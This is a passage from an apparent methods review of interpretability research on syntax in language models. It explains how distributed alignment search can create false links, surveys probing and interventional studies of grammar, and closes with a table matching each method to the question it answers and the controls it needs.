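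Their example is a rule that English lacks, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. They imagine adding a unit to a language model that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing. Suppose the model's state has two values, the first for gender and the second for grammatical number, where −1 means singular and 1 means plural. "The man" is (−2, −1), and "the woman" is (2, −1). Replacing the component of "the man" along the direction (1, 1) with that of "the woman" adds (2, 2), which gives (0, 1). The model now predicts "are" after "the man next to the counter", as if it followed the invented rule.

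The model constantly uses the number direction in this example, whereas the second unit in Makelov and colleagues' network was always 0. The problem remains when searching the residual stream, because both directions can exist there. Testing an untrained model might not reveal the problem either, because training may have created the direction that controls number. Real models don't have the gender unit added in this example, but they often contain directions that separate inputs by features irrelevant to the task.

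Sutter and colleagues report finding such links in pretrained models for agreement and two-digit addition. Their linear maps were slightly more flexible than the rotations in ordinary DAS, so the filler-gap results do not necessarily have the same fault, but the gender example needs only one ordinary direction.

In a filler-gap experiment, DAS could link a direction that detects "who" to one that makes a full stop more likely. The link would transfer between constructions that begin with "who", even if the model did not use the first direction to predict the full stop. A good control would train DAS on a pairing that no rule of English supports, such as gender and verb number. If DAS did as well on the false rule as on the real one, its success on the real one would be little evidence that the model uses that rule.

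Kumon and Yanaka's patching and Rozner and Shain's brief retraining also support a shared filler-gap mechanism, and neither method can create a false link the way DAS can.

### What most studies have measured

Relatively few studies have used methods that could distinguish the two accounts. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reports that 19% of the 337 articles it surveyed used interventional methods, which change something inside a model and measure the effect. In the rest, researchers only observed the model's outputs or activations.

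Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported finding syntactic information, and of 140 studies of internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Graichen and colleagues caution that researchers are more likely to publish positive findings. Even without that bias, the figures would be weak evidence of how models store grammar, because a probe fitted on all the nouns succeeds equally well in Models A and B.

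Probe results also don't match how well models perform. On BLiMP, the models' median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for polarity items, quantifiers, islands and the links between pronouns and nouns. Probes did about equally well on all of these phenomena. If probes measured the knowledge that models use, they should have done worse where the models do worse. Graichen and colleagues take the mismatch as further evidence that a successful probe is not a reliable sign that the model uses the information the probe finds.

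In the survey, models that do well on one BLiMP phenomenon tend to do well on the others, and Graichen and colleagues suggest that this reflects a general syntactic ability. The correlation could also have a simpler cause, since larger models and models trained on more text score higher overall. Even a model that stored every pattern separately would improve on all of them if it saw more examples of each.

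Most research concerns parts of speech, sentence structure and agreement. Filler-gap dependencies, polarity items, ellipsis and pronoun reference have received much less attention. As a result, the evidence for sharing is limited, since much of it comes from the same seven filler-gap constructions.

Only 42 of the articles used a benchmark, and 29 of those used BLiMP. Graichen and colleagues tried to compare studies of internal mechanisms by method and phenomenon, but the groups were too small and varied to combine. They instead recorded whether each study claimed to have found syntactic knowledge, but both accounts predict that models have such knowledge. They list as open questions whether larger models generalise better or memorise more, and when models fall back on superficial statistical patterns.

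The survey stops in July 2025, so it omits the 2026 experiments on shared units, attention heads and training data. Those experiments use interventions more often, but few of them compare common and rare words inside the model. None of the methods applied to Models A and B would show whether repetition had strengthened a component, so testing the effect of frequency still requires controlled training data.

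### Matching methods to questions

For each method, the table lists the question it can answer, a wrong conclusion researchers might draw from it, and the controls that would help prevent that mistake.

| Method | Question it answers | Typical false conclusion | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tests, such as minimal pairs | Does the model follow the pattern, and for which words? | Success on regular words proves that the model stores a rule. | Give the same test to learners that only memorise or reason by analogy. |
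| Probe | Does the state contain this information? | The model uses the information, in the same form for every word. | Test words left out of the fitting, then change the state and measure the output. |
| Unit selection and ablation | Does the model need these units? | The units do nothing except grammar. | Remove random units, try average values instead of zeros, and test unrelated abilities. |
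| Circuit search | Which parts are enough to reproduce the behaviour? | Different circuits mean different mechanisms. | Repeat the search within one construction, and test each circuit on the other construction. |
| Activation patching | Does the information at this place affect the prediction? | All words share one code there. | Measure the effect separately for common, rare and new words. |
| DAS | Can a swap along one direction change the output as expected? | The model itself uses that direction. | Test new words, an untrained model and a false rule, and compare the effect with a swap of the whole state. |
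| Decomposition | How much of the state is specific to the word, the category or their combination? | A large interaction means that the rule is item-specific. | Remove the interaction and measure the output. |
| Checkpoints | When does a component appear or change? | Common patterns appear first because they are common. | Train models that differ only in the frequency of the pattern. |
| Altered training data | Does this part of the data cause the behaviour? | The change affected one particular component. | Use several random seeds and equal amounts of text, then intervene inside each model. |
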